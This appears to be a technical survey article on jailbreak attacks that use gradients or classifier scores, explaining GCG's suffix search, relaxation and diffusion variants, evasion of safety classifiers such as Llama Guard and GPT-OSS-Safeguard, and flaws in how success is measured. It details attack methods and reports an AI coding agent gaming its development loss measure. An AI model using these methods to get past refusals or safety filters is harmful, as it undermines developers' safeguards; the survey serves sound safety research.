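# Jailbreak attacks that need gradients or classifier scores, and why they rarely fit deployed systems

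## Gradients, scores and decisions: what an attacker may see

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer built safeguards to prevent, such as instructions for a serious crime. It can be anything from a role-play story written by hand to a string of near-gibberish found by a computer search. Some jailbreaks work for a single request. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the cut-off for "most" varies between studies.

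Many published jailbreak methods search for a working prompt automatically, guided by gradients computed inside the model or by scores that the model or its filter returns. People who use a chatbot through its website do not normally receive either. Whether a laboratory attack would work on a deployed system therefore depends largely on what the researchers could see while they built it.

### Two barriers

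A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Developers train their models further so that a refusal is the likely continuation of a harmful request. This trained refusal is the first barrier, and it is stored in the same weights (the model's learned numbers) that produce every other answer.

The other barrier is a safety classifier, a separate model or component that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one classifier that checks the user's input and another that checks the answer as it streams out. The input classifier can also catch attempts to get around the output classifier. A third design is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the protected model's internal activations,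 the numbers that model computes on the way to its next token.

An attacker who faces both barriers needs one input that gets the model to answer and gets both the request and the answer past the classifiers. These goals can conflict, because disguising a request enough to pass a filter may also leave the model unable to do the task. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* ("SoK" means "systematization of knowledge"), ran 16 prompt-only attacks on five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On average, the attacks turned a harmless response into a harmful one for 21.2% of requests. They turned a harmful response into a harmless one for 20.3%, in some cases because the model could not understand the rewritten request.

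### From loss to decision

An automatic search compares candidate prompts by their loss, a number it tries to lower. For attacks on a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output the attacker wants, such as an opening in which the model agrees to help. If the model gives the first token of that opening a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A change to the prompt that raises the probability to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 2.3. The loss for a longer output is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

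The gradient is a list of slopes that shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the loss. Computing it exactly requires the model's weights. Text changes by whole tokens rather than in small steps, so an attacker can use the gradient only to guess which token swaps are worth trying.

A safety classifier gives each input a score, such as the probability of harm, and the system blocks the input if the score is above a threshold. An outsider sees only the one-bit decision: blocked or not blocked. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, described classifiers such as spam and malware filters in the same way. They compute a continuous function g(x) of the input and assign a label that depends only on whether g(x) is above or below a cut-off.

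Three levels of access follow from this:

- **White-box access:** the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients.
- **Grey-box access:** the attacker lacks the weights but sees partial signals such as scores or log-probabilities.
- **Black-box access:** the attacker sees only ordinary outputs or the decision.

An attacker's level of access depends roughly on how a company releases its model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) pairs white-box attacks with open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and black-box attacks with commercial services such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

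### One text at three levels of access

Take an invented classifier that checks a text for three words. It adds a weight for each word present, together with a constant:

h = 3.6x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 0.7x₃ − 1.5

Each x is 1 if its word is in the text and 0 if not. The logistic function g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) turns h into a harm score between 0 and 1. The threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to h = 0. A text with all three words has h = 5.3 and a score of 0.995. If the attacker replaces the third word with a synonym that has zero weight, the score falls to 0.990.

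| Text | h | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words | 5.3 | 0.995 | blocked |
| Third word replaced | 4.6 | 0.990 | blocked |
| First word replaced | 1.7 | 0.846 | blocked |
| First and second words replaced | −0.8 | 0.310 | not blocked |

With white-box access, the attacker can use the score as the loss and compute its slope for each word before trying any change. For a logistic score g, that slope is g(1 − g) times the word's weight. Here g(1 − g) is about 0.005 and the three slopes are 0.018, 0.012 and 0.003, so the attacker can see that the third word was the least useful one to change.

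With grey-box access, the attacker sees only that the score has fallen from 0.995 to 0.990, not a list ranking the words. The drop is small because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, but it covers 13% of the distance to the threshold in h. The attacker keeps the change and tries another. Testing each word in turn recovers the same ranking that the gradient gave, but takes one query per word.

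An attacker with black-box access sees "blocked" both times and cannot tell whether the swap helped, hurt or did nothing. Even the best single swap, which lowers the score to 0.846, still returns "blocked". The decision changes only when the two heaviest words are both replaced. The attacker could try all eight combinations of these three words, but twenty words with one alternative each allow more than a million.

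When the defense is the model's own refusals, a black-box attacker often learns more than one bit of information from a reply, because the reply is text and may be a flat refusal, a partial answer or a full one.

### Where the terms came from

These distinctions come from research on fooling classifiers, much of it on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They had access to the networks themselves, so they could optimise the pixels directly. They found such a change for every network and image they studied, and it was usually too faint for a person to notice. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some the team had trained on different data.

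That last finding gave attackers a way around missing access. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model, which they hold and use in place of the real target, and then tries it on the target. This needs gradients from the surrogate but only black-box access to the target. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows its black-box attackers to use surrogates.

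Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, classified attacks by whether they rely on gradients, scores, transfer from a substitute model, or the final decision alone. They argued that real applications rarely expose scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries an attack needs when it receives less information. Against a standard image classifier, their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries when it received the probabilities of all classes. When it received only the top label, the median was 2.7 million, more than 200 times as many, and the attack still succeeded on 90% of the images.

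The label-only attack added random noise to an image many times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label, which gave a rough score. It also started from an image that already had that label. Both steps are easy with images. The figures therefore show how much access to scores helped in that setting, but not how many queries a text attack would need.

"Grey-box" has no single meaning. Biggio and colleagues contrasted an attacker who has perfect knowledge of the classifier with one who knows its type and input features but not the trained model. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* called the second case "grey box". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly uses the term for partial knowledge of a system, such as knowing its architecture but not its parameters. Under NIST's scheme, an attacker who only sends queries and receives confidence scores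 is a black-box attacker, as in the work of Ilyas and colleagues.

Jailbreak papers tend to classify access by what the system returns, but they disagree on the categories. Hong and colleagues class log-probabilities as a grey-box signal. So does *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which treats such access as a restricted form of white-box. *TASO* (2025), a paper on an attack that optimises prompt templates and suffixes, counts the same signal as black-box access, citing an OpenAI interface that supplied log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens. *SoK: A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) has no grey-box category and classes even partial visibility of a model's internals as white-box.

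An attack reported as "black-box" may have relied on numbers that the target's ordinary users never receive. Below, an attack that uses returned scores or log-probabilities counts as grey-box, whatever its authors call it.

### Counting successes

Most studies sum up an attack in an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it works, by a stated test of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whatever applies the test the judge. It may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model; it takes a request and a response and returns 1 or 0. If the attacker may try each request several times, the usual rate is

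attack success rate = (requests with at least one response judged successful) ÷ (requests tested)

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many tries it gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed on about 60% of requests (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) if it gets 90 independent attempts at each.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. A language model used a rubric to judge whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by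 the keyword check and 2.7% by the rubric. The team read the 50 selected responses from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The same study included GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that uses gradients. On Vicuna-7B, its success rate was 90% when judged by keywords, 36% by the classifier and 34% by the rubric. Without a jailbreak, the model's answers passed the rubric on 24% of the requests, so GCG added about ten percentage points. The researchers adapted each attack to fit their computing budget and did not try to reproduce earlier papers' scores, so these figures are better evidence about judges than about GCG at full strength.

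The same classifier can label the same response harmful or harmless depending on which prompt accompanies it. Hong and colleagues ran saved responses from one attack twice through the classifier of HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. The classifier marked 83% to 94% of the responses as harmful when each was paired with the attacker's rewritten prompt, depending on which helper model had written the prompts, but only 3% to 18% when each was paired with the original harmful request.

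Comparing automated judges with human labels gives some idea of which ones to trust. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) did this for six judges. On 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, the judge from JailbreakBench, another common benchmark, had a precision of 64.7%, so about one in three of the successes it reported were failures by the human labels. The best of the six, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, and it wrongly passed 3.9% of the failed responses. The ranking calls for some caution because both of Mu's datasets came from teams that had also built one of the six judges, JADES among them.

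Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even when the same judge scores two attacks, their success rates are not comparable if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose each attack truly succeeds on 20% of requests, and the judge recognises every true success. If the judge also wrongly counts 5% of one attack's failures and 40% of the other's as successes, the measured rates are 24% and 52%.

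Success is simpler to measure in studies that attack a safety classifier on its own, because they only check whether the score fell below the threshold. That check is objective, but it doesn't cover the model behind the classifier, which may still refuse the text or give a useless answer. A 90% evasion rate can therefore overstate how often an attacker would obtain harmful help.

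## Laboratory attacks that use gradients on open-weight models

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard example of a jailbreak attack that needs a model's weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and much later work on gradient attacks modifies it or uses it as a baseline. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of extra tokens. A search changes those tokens one at a time, and the finished suffix usually reads as near-gibberish.

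### An agreeing opening as the target

GCG minimizes the negative log-probability of an answer's opening, a phrase beginning "Sure, here is" in which the model agrees and restates the task. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to do the task. Targeting a full harmful answer would be more direct, but a request has many possible harmful answers, and the attacker normally doesn't have one to aim at.

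Write x for the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the wanted opening. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(y₁, y₂, … | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The attacker can compute this loss without generating any text. A single run of the model over the prompt and the opening, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every token in the opening. At a loss of 0.7, the model would produce the whole opening about half the time if it sampled tokens at those probabilities.

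The target restates the task because, if it were only the word "Sure", a suffix could lower the loss by making the model drop the request and, in the paper's example, tell a joke. A longer opening makes that less likely, but the loss still doesn't measure what follows. If the model produces the opening and then refuses or writes something harmless, the loss is just as low as if it had given real help.

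### One step of the search

GCG uses one-hot vectors to compute a gradient for whole tokens. Each vector has one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for all others. Multiplying the vector by the model's embedding table gives the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the rest of the model uses.

If the attacker pretends that the entries of the one-hot vector can take any value, the loss has a slope for each of them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive that slope with the chain rule. For token v at position i it is

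g(v, i) = ∇L(eᵢ) · E(v)

Here eᵢ is the current embedding at position i, ∇L(eᵢ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, and E(v) is the embedding of token v. Subtracting the current token's slope from g(v, i) estimates how much the loss would change if v replaced that token. A single backward pass, which runs through the model in reverse to compute gradients, gives the slopes for every token at every position.

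In the 2023 experiments, with 20 suffix tokens, each step of GCG went as follows:

1. Compute the slope of every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, each of which changes one token at one position.
4. Compute the exact loss of each of the 512 resulting prompts.
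5. Continue from the prompt with the lowest loss.

The last step is the "greedy" part of the name: GCG takes the best swap it has found and doesn't plan ahead.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

An attacker who skips steps 3 and 4 and swaps in the token with the best estimated change in loss can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, and the loss for an embedding e is (e − 1)². The loss is now 1 and the slope is −2, so the estimated change for a token at e is −2e.

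| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.96 |
| B | 1.5 | −3.0 | −0.75 |
| C | 3.0 | −6.0 | +3.00 |
| D | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.25 |

C ranks first by slope, but swapping it in would raise the loss from 1 to 4. The slope estimate assumes a straight line, and the curve turns upwards before it reaches C. An attacker who computes the true losses of the three tokens with the best estimates will pick A, the best of the four.

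The same problem occurs with real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, point out that the estimate omits terms that can become large when the old and new embeddings are far apart. They ranked shortlisted tokens by slope and by true change in loss, and the agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

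That comparison covers only tokens already on the shortlist, so it doesn't show that the shortlist is useless. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, tested tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and found that more of the real improvements came from tokens with favourable slopes. The slopes also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting marks. The gradient is therefore a reasonable way to narrow the vocabulary to a few hundred candidates, but a poor way to choose among them.

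### What the shortlist saves, and which steps need weights

Vicuna and Llama-2, the two open models in the 2023 experiments, have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, so 20 positions allow about 640,000 single-token swaps at each step. Testing them all for 500 steps would take 320 million forward passes. GCG tests 512 swaps per step, or 256,000 in all, which is 1,250 times fewer, and adds one gradient computation per step.

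The steps differ in the access they require:

| Step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Compute the slopes | The model's weights |
| Shortlist tokens and draw swaps | The slopes |
| Compute the loss of each candidate | A loss value for any prompt the attacker chooses |
| Keep the best candidate | Those loss values |

Only the step in the first row needs a gradient, although the step in the third takes most of the computing. The attack in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tests and accepts candidates exactly as GCG does, but replaces the backward pass with a predictor that estimates the gradient from the model's hidden activations. This saves time, but the attacker still needs access to the model's internals.

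An attacker without gradients could draw the 512 swaps from all 640,000 possible ones instead of the 5,120 on the shortlists, but fewer would probably help. The attacker would still need to know the probability that the model gives to a sentence of the attacker's choosing. An ordinary chatbot reply doesn't include that probability.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two kinds of task, and attacked the first 100 items of each. An attack on a "harmful string" succeeded only if the model output that exact text. An attack on a "harmful behaviour" required the model to make a reasonable attempt at carrying out an instruction, and a person sometimes had to judge whether it had. They compared GCG with three earlier methods, giving each 20 tokens and 500 steps.

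| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Vicuna-7B, behaviours | Llama-2-7B, exact strings | Llama-2-7B, behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

AutoPrompt is almost the same algorithm as GCG, but at each step it chooses one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. Spreading the tests out raised the share of target strings that Vicuna output exactly from 25% to 88%, with the same number of tests per step.

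The string results are scored by exact match, so no judge can inflate them. They are strong evidence that the search can control the model's output, but weaker evidence of harm, because an attacker who can specify the string already has it. AutoPrompt's 95% success rate on the behaviours suggests that Vicuna was an easy target.

The 2023 paper also produced universal suffixes, which work on many different requests. To train one, the researchers summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A single suffix then worked on 98 of 100 new requests on Vicuna and 84 of 100 on Llama-2. The researchers also used such suffixes in transfer attacks on closed models.

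### Coordinate descent since GCG

GCG belongs to a family of coordinate-descent methods, which change a prompt one position at a time. Its predecessor HotFlip (2017) took the replacement with the best slope, which would have been token C in the example above. AutoPrompt (2020) added an exact test of several candidates. ARCA (2023) averages the slopes at several possible tokens, so its estimate depends less on the current token.

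Later variants mostly try to find a working suffix with fewer tests. Faster-GCG penalises candidates whose embeddings are far from the current token's, which raised the agreement between the two rankings from 0.044 to 0.285. It also favours better-ranked candidates when it draws swaps and skips suffixes it has already tested; such repeats made up about 6% of GCG's tests. With 32,000 tests per request instead of 256,000, Faster-GCG reached an average success rate of 78.1% on five open models, the newest from February 2026.

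TAO-Attack changes both the ranking and the loss. It first keeps the candidates whose embeddings lie closest to the direction that reduces the loss, then considers how far each would move. Its loss also penalises refusals that follow the agreeing opening and, once that opening appears, any harmless continuation the model is currently producing. Xu and colleagues report a 100% success rate on three models from 2023, on which GCG scored between 54% and 98%. I-GCG, an earlier variant that can change several tokens in one step, also reached 100% on all three.

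*TACS* (2026) found that the greedy choice, the candidate with the lowest loss at a given step, is often not the one that leads to a successful jailbreak. It scores candidates partly by where the search seems to be heading. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with universal suffixes, whose average loss over many requests can fall because the easy requests get easier. Its method gives more weight to hard requests and runs many short searches before continuing the promising ones. Researchers have also begun to automate the design of such variants.

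### Continuous relaxation

In the second family of methods, each position holds a mixture of tokens during the search, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the percentages. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) points out that a search over continuous values can improve all positions at once, whereas GCG replaces one token at a time.

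The attacker has to turn a mixture of tokens back into real tokens to get text. GBDA, one of the methods that GCG beat in 2023, uses Gumbel-softmax, which draws random samples from each position's probabilities that nearly select one token. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) uses the same technique in Soft-GCG, a variant in which each mixture should end up close to a single token.

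*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) treats each position as a mixture of tokens, with a number for each token's share. After each gradient step, it moves these numbers to the nearest valid mixture, in which none is negative and they add up to 1. This tends to set many of them to zero. A further correction limits how widely the mixture can spread over different tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same procedure and describes the final conversion to text. The attack takes the token with the largest share at each position, writes the result out as text and splits that text into tokens again, because the new tokens may differ from the ones it chose.

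Converting optimized embeddings into real tokens can undo much of what the search achieved. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack a model through free embeddings that match no real token, but public chatbots accept only text. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods struggle to force a model to begin its reply with exact words because the conversion loses precision. In 2023 tests, two of these methods, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the exact target strings.

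### Search without gradients

The remaining family of attacks uses the model's loss but not its gradient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a very simple version as a baseline against classifiers. This attack draws ten random tokens as a suffix, runs the model once, keeps the suffix if its loss is the lowest so far, and repeats. AutoDAN instead uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates prompts over many rounds.

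Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), from Turbal and colleagues' paper, gets its candidates from a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing token using the text on both sides. The candidates therefore read like normal language. The attack then scores them with log-probabilities from the target model and keeps the best one.

The team compared GCD with GCG and other attacks on 48 harmful requests. They allowed about an hour of computing for each attack and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the results.

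| Target | No attack | GCG | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 69% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4% | 4% | 71% |

The comparison somewhat favours GCD, which also used two other language models to pick its final prompt from a pool of at least eight. Even so, the results show that a low GCG score is weak evidence that a model is robust. GCG found no working prompts for Llama-3-8B, but GCD's 85% success rate on the same model shows that they existed. The researchers had also compressed the target models by storing their weights in 4-bit form, and GCG's success rate on an uncompressed Llama-3-8B was 25%.

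GCD fits the definition of a grey-box attack, but its tests used open-weight models. It also assumes that the attacker can get the log-probability of any continuation, which is more than a list of the most likely next tokens provides.

### GCG on GPT-OSS-20B

Most tests of GCG have used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, and on two much smaller models. They used requests from AdvBench and a set of harmful coding requests that GPT-4o wrote for the study.

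They measured success in two ways. Prefix matching, also called the keyword check, searched each response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The semantic judge used GPT-4o to classify whether the response would help someone do harm.

| Target | Requests | Prefix matching | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
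| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | not reported | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | not reported | 12.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B has no prefix-matching rate because the check did not work on it. The model writes out its reasoning, which rarely contains the listed refusal phrases even when the model goes on to give no harmful help. The evidence for a gap between the two measures therefore comes from the smaller models, where the gap was about 30 percentage points on AdvBench.

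The 4.0% also needs care, because a longer search might well have found more. To save computing, the team tested 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, which is about a thirteenth of the 2023 budget. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack better, but their three models also come from different developers and were trained differently. With so few models, the effect of size is hard to separate from those differences.

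The higher rate on coding requests is perhaps the more useful finding about GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model checks in its reasoning whether its answer would be harmful, and that harmful intent is harder to recognise in code.

### Why prefix matching inflates the results

A response without a refusal phrase may still be a refusal in other words, an unfinished answer or an answer to a different question. *AdvPrefix* (2024) similarly sorts failed GCG attacks into direct refusals, incomplete answers and answers unfaithful to the request. GCG is especially prone to failures that a keyword check misses, because its loss rewards the start of an agreeing answer, and such an answer will often pass the check whatever comes next.

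*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used GCG to build universal suffixes for two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models complied but wrote about unrelated topics, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, their answers averaged 0.049 and 0.026. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B under the same attack averaged about 0.28.

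A better search can widen the gap between the prefix-matching rate and the success rate judged by GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues tested a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B and AdvBench, it raised the prefix-matching rate from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the GPT-4o-judged rate went from 39.9% to 37.8%, a change within the margin of error.

Other studies have found the same inflation. Nguyen and colleagues measured GCG's success rate on Qwen3-8B as 74% by keyword matching and 28% by the rubric. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that keyword matching correlated poorly with human judgements across several attacks.

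*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared keyword matching with human labels. One of the researchers followed written guidelines to label 1,040 responses to GCG prompts from Llama-2 and Llama-3, and counted 48 successes. The keyword check missed 7 of these and counted 27 others as successes, so about 40% of the successes it reported were false by the human labels. The team also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and found that 14 used this kind of matching, often alongside other judges.

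The judge is only part of the reason why published GCG rates vary so much. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested it on five open models with GPT-4 as judge and got rates from 11% on a DeepSeek model to 94% on Mistral-7B. Even on a single model, Llama-2-7B, the results range widely:

| Study | Requests | Test of success | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 | A reasonable attempt at the task | 56% |
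| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | Keywords | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | Rubric | 18% |
| Wan and colleagues | 520 | Human labels | 4.2% |

The way responses were judged cannot by itself explain the last row. Wan and colleagues also ran eight automated evaluators on their responses, and none gave a success rate above 8%. Most of the difference from 2023 must come from how the teams ran the attack or which requests they chose. The position of the extra tokens also matters. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimised them to go before the request instead of after it, the success rate rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B.

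### What full access can and cannot establish

A suffix found with gradients is ordinary text, so anyone who had it could type it in and the model would respond the same way. A successful attack therefore shows a gap in the model's refusals, which matters to any developer who relies on them. It also shows that someone with the weights can find the gap in a practical amount of computing time.

There are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tested random suffixes chosen without a search and concluded that random text does not account for its attack's success. The search depends on comparing hundreds of losses at every step, many of which differ only slightly. An outsider who sees only refusals or blocks does not have these losses and so cannot search for a suffix in the same way.

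People who have a model's weights rarely need an adversarial suffix to get harmful answers, because they can edit the model instead. Wan and colleagues compared GCG with a method that removes the direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. This method outperformed GCG by 58 to 91 percentage points across eight evaluators. GCG would pose the greatest practical threat where attackers cannot edit the model, but those attackers usually cannot compute its gradients either.

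These experiments also mostly leave out the second barrier, the separate filter. Turbal and colleagues added one that blocks prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to a language model. GCG's success rate fell to zero on all four of their targets. In practice, the filter would also block 10% of ordinary prompts at the threshold they chose. GCG was not optimized to pass the filter, because its loss did not include it. GCD, which includes perplexity in its loss, kept its full success rate.

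## Laboratory attacks on separate safety classifiers

A suffix search can target a safety classifier instead of the model it protects. The search is nearly the same, but the loss measures how close the classifier is to letting the text through.

### A verdict as the target

Some classifiers compute a harm score directly, and the attacker can use that score as the loss, as in the three-word example above. Others are language models that take a request and write a verdict. For these the loss is

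L(x) = −log p(safe | policy, x)

Here x is the request with its suffix, and the policy is the text that defines what the classifier should block. Suppose the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.02, which gives a loss of 3.9. A suffix that raises the probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.5, and a classifier that picks the more likely of two verdicts passes the request.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to grade a request's harmfulness from 0 to 100. The filter averages the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, and combines the result with a second grade for harmlessness. By default, it blocks the request if the combined score is above 50. An attacker with the model's weights could compute how each token affects that score.

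Either loss tracks success more closely than GCG's usual one, because a classifier's verdict decides the matter as far as the filter is concerned.

### Passing the filter is not getting an answer

The attacker wants a harmful answer, however, and a "safe" verdict doesn't provide one. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write out the conditions for a system with one classifier on the request and another on the response. If q is the request, m(q) the model's response, f₁ and f₂ the two harm scores and t₁ and t₂ their thresholds, the user receives

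m(q) if f₁(q) < t₁ and f₂(m(q)) < t₂, and otherwise nothing

They judge the harm in the response against the attacker's original request, not the disguised version.

An attack's overall success rate is the product of its success rates at each stage. In a hypothetical example, if 80% of prompts pass the first classifier, the model gives a harmful answer to 30% of those, and half of these answers pass the second classifier, the attack succeeds on 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12% of requests. Each rate covers only the prompts that got through the previous stage. Multiplying rates from separate experiments could give a badly wrong result, because the model may refuse prompts that pass the first classifier more or less often than it refuses other prompts.

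Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities for Llama Guard, an open-weight classifier from Meta, when it screened requests to Llama-3-8B. They used six existing attacks, four of which appear here with the average of all six:

| Attack | Harmful answer, no filter | Passed Llama Guard | Harmful answer, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 7.8% | 56.2% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
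| MultiJail (translated requests) | 4.4% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 22.7% | 99.8% | 22.7% |
| Average of six attacks | 10.0% | 70.1% | 9.2% |

About 70% of the prompts passed the filter, but only 9.2% produced a harmful answer. Most of the protection came from the model's own refusals. In the GCG row, Llama Guard blocked 62% of the prompts but lowered the success rate by only three percentage points, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

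Unlike in those attacks, Zhang and colleagues also targeted Llama Guard directly, using a random search that changed a suffix to make it let a request through. The search got 47.1% of prompts past Llama Guard, and 5.7% led to a harmful answer.

McKenzie and colleagues encountered the conflict between the two barriers. When they added strings designed to get past the classifiers, their prompts worked less well on the same model without classifiers. The responses were sometimes less helpful or off topic.

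### Claudini: AI agents that write search algorithms

The most thorough gradient attack on a published safety classifier targets GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons in text about how the policy applies, and outputs a conclusion. Whoever deploys the model writes the policy and decides what to do with the conclusion.

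A gradient attack is harder to set up when the classifier reasons before giving its verdict, because the verdict's probability depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet and that changes with the attack suffix. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) got around this by targeting an output in which the classifier skips its reasoning and calls the request safe. Deployers could presumably stop this version of the attack by rejecting any verdict that comes without reasoning.

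The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, work as a coding agent and design the search algorithms. It did not write any jailbreak prompts itself. It started with a library of more than 30 published attacks, their results and a function that computed the loss. In each round, it reviewed the results so far, wrote a new algorithm and ran it.

During development, the agent worked on a single harmful request, with a small budget of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) per attempt. Over 96 experiments in the first run, it reduced the loss from 4.969 to 1.188. After that, it mostly gamed the measure by trying random starting points until one happened to do well and by starting new searches from suffixes that earlier searches had found. The training loss fell as low as 0.028, but these tricks did not help on new requests.

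The test used 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack, 300 times the development budget. GCG's original 256,000 tests would need roughly the same amount of compute on a 7-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 80 tokens, so a well-equipped laboratory could easily supply that much.

| Method | Requests that passed GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B |
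|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Best new method | 32 of 40 (80%) |

These are not universal jailbreaks, because the attacker runs a new search for each request. The ranking is also more reliable than the exact rates, since the new methods were ahead in both versions of the paper but the rates changed. The earlier version, with the same test budget, reported at most 10% for GCG and three of its successors, and 40% for the best new method. The current version reports 75% for that method, although an appendix still gives 40%.

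### What the agents took from earlier attacks

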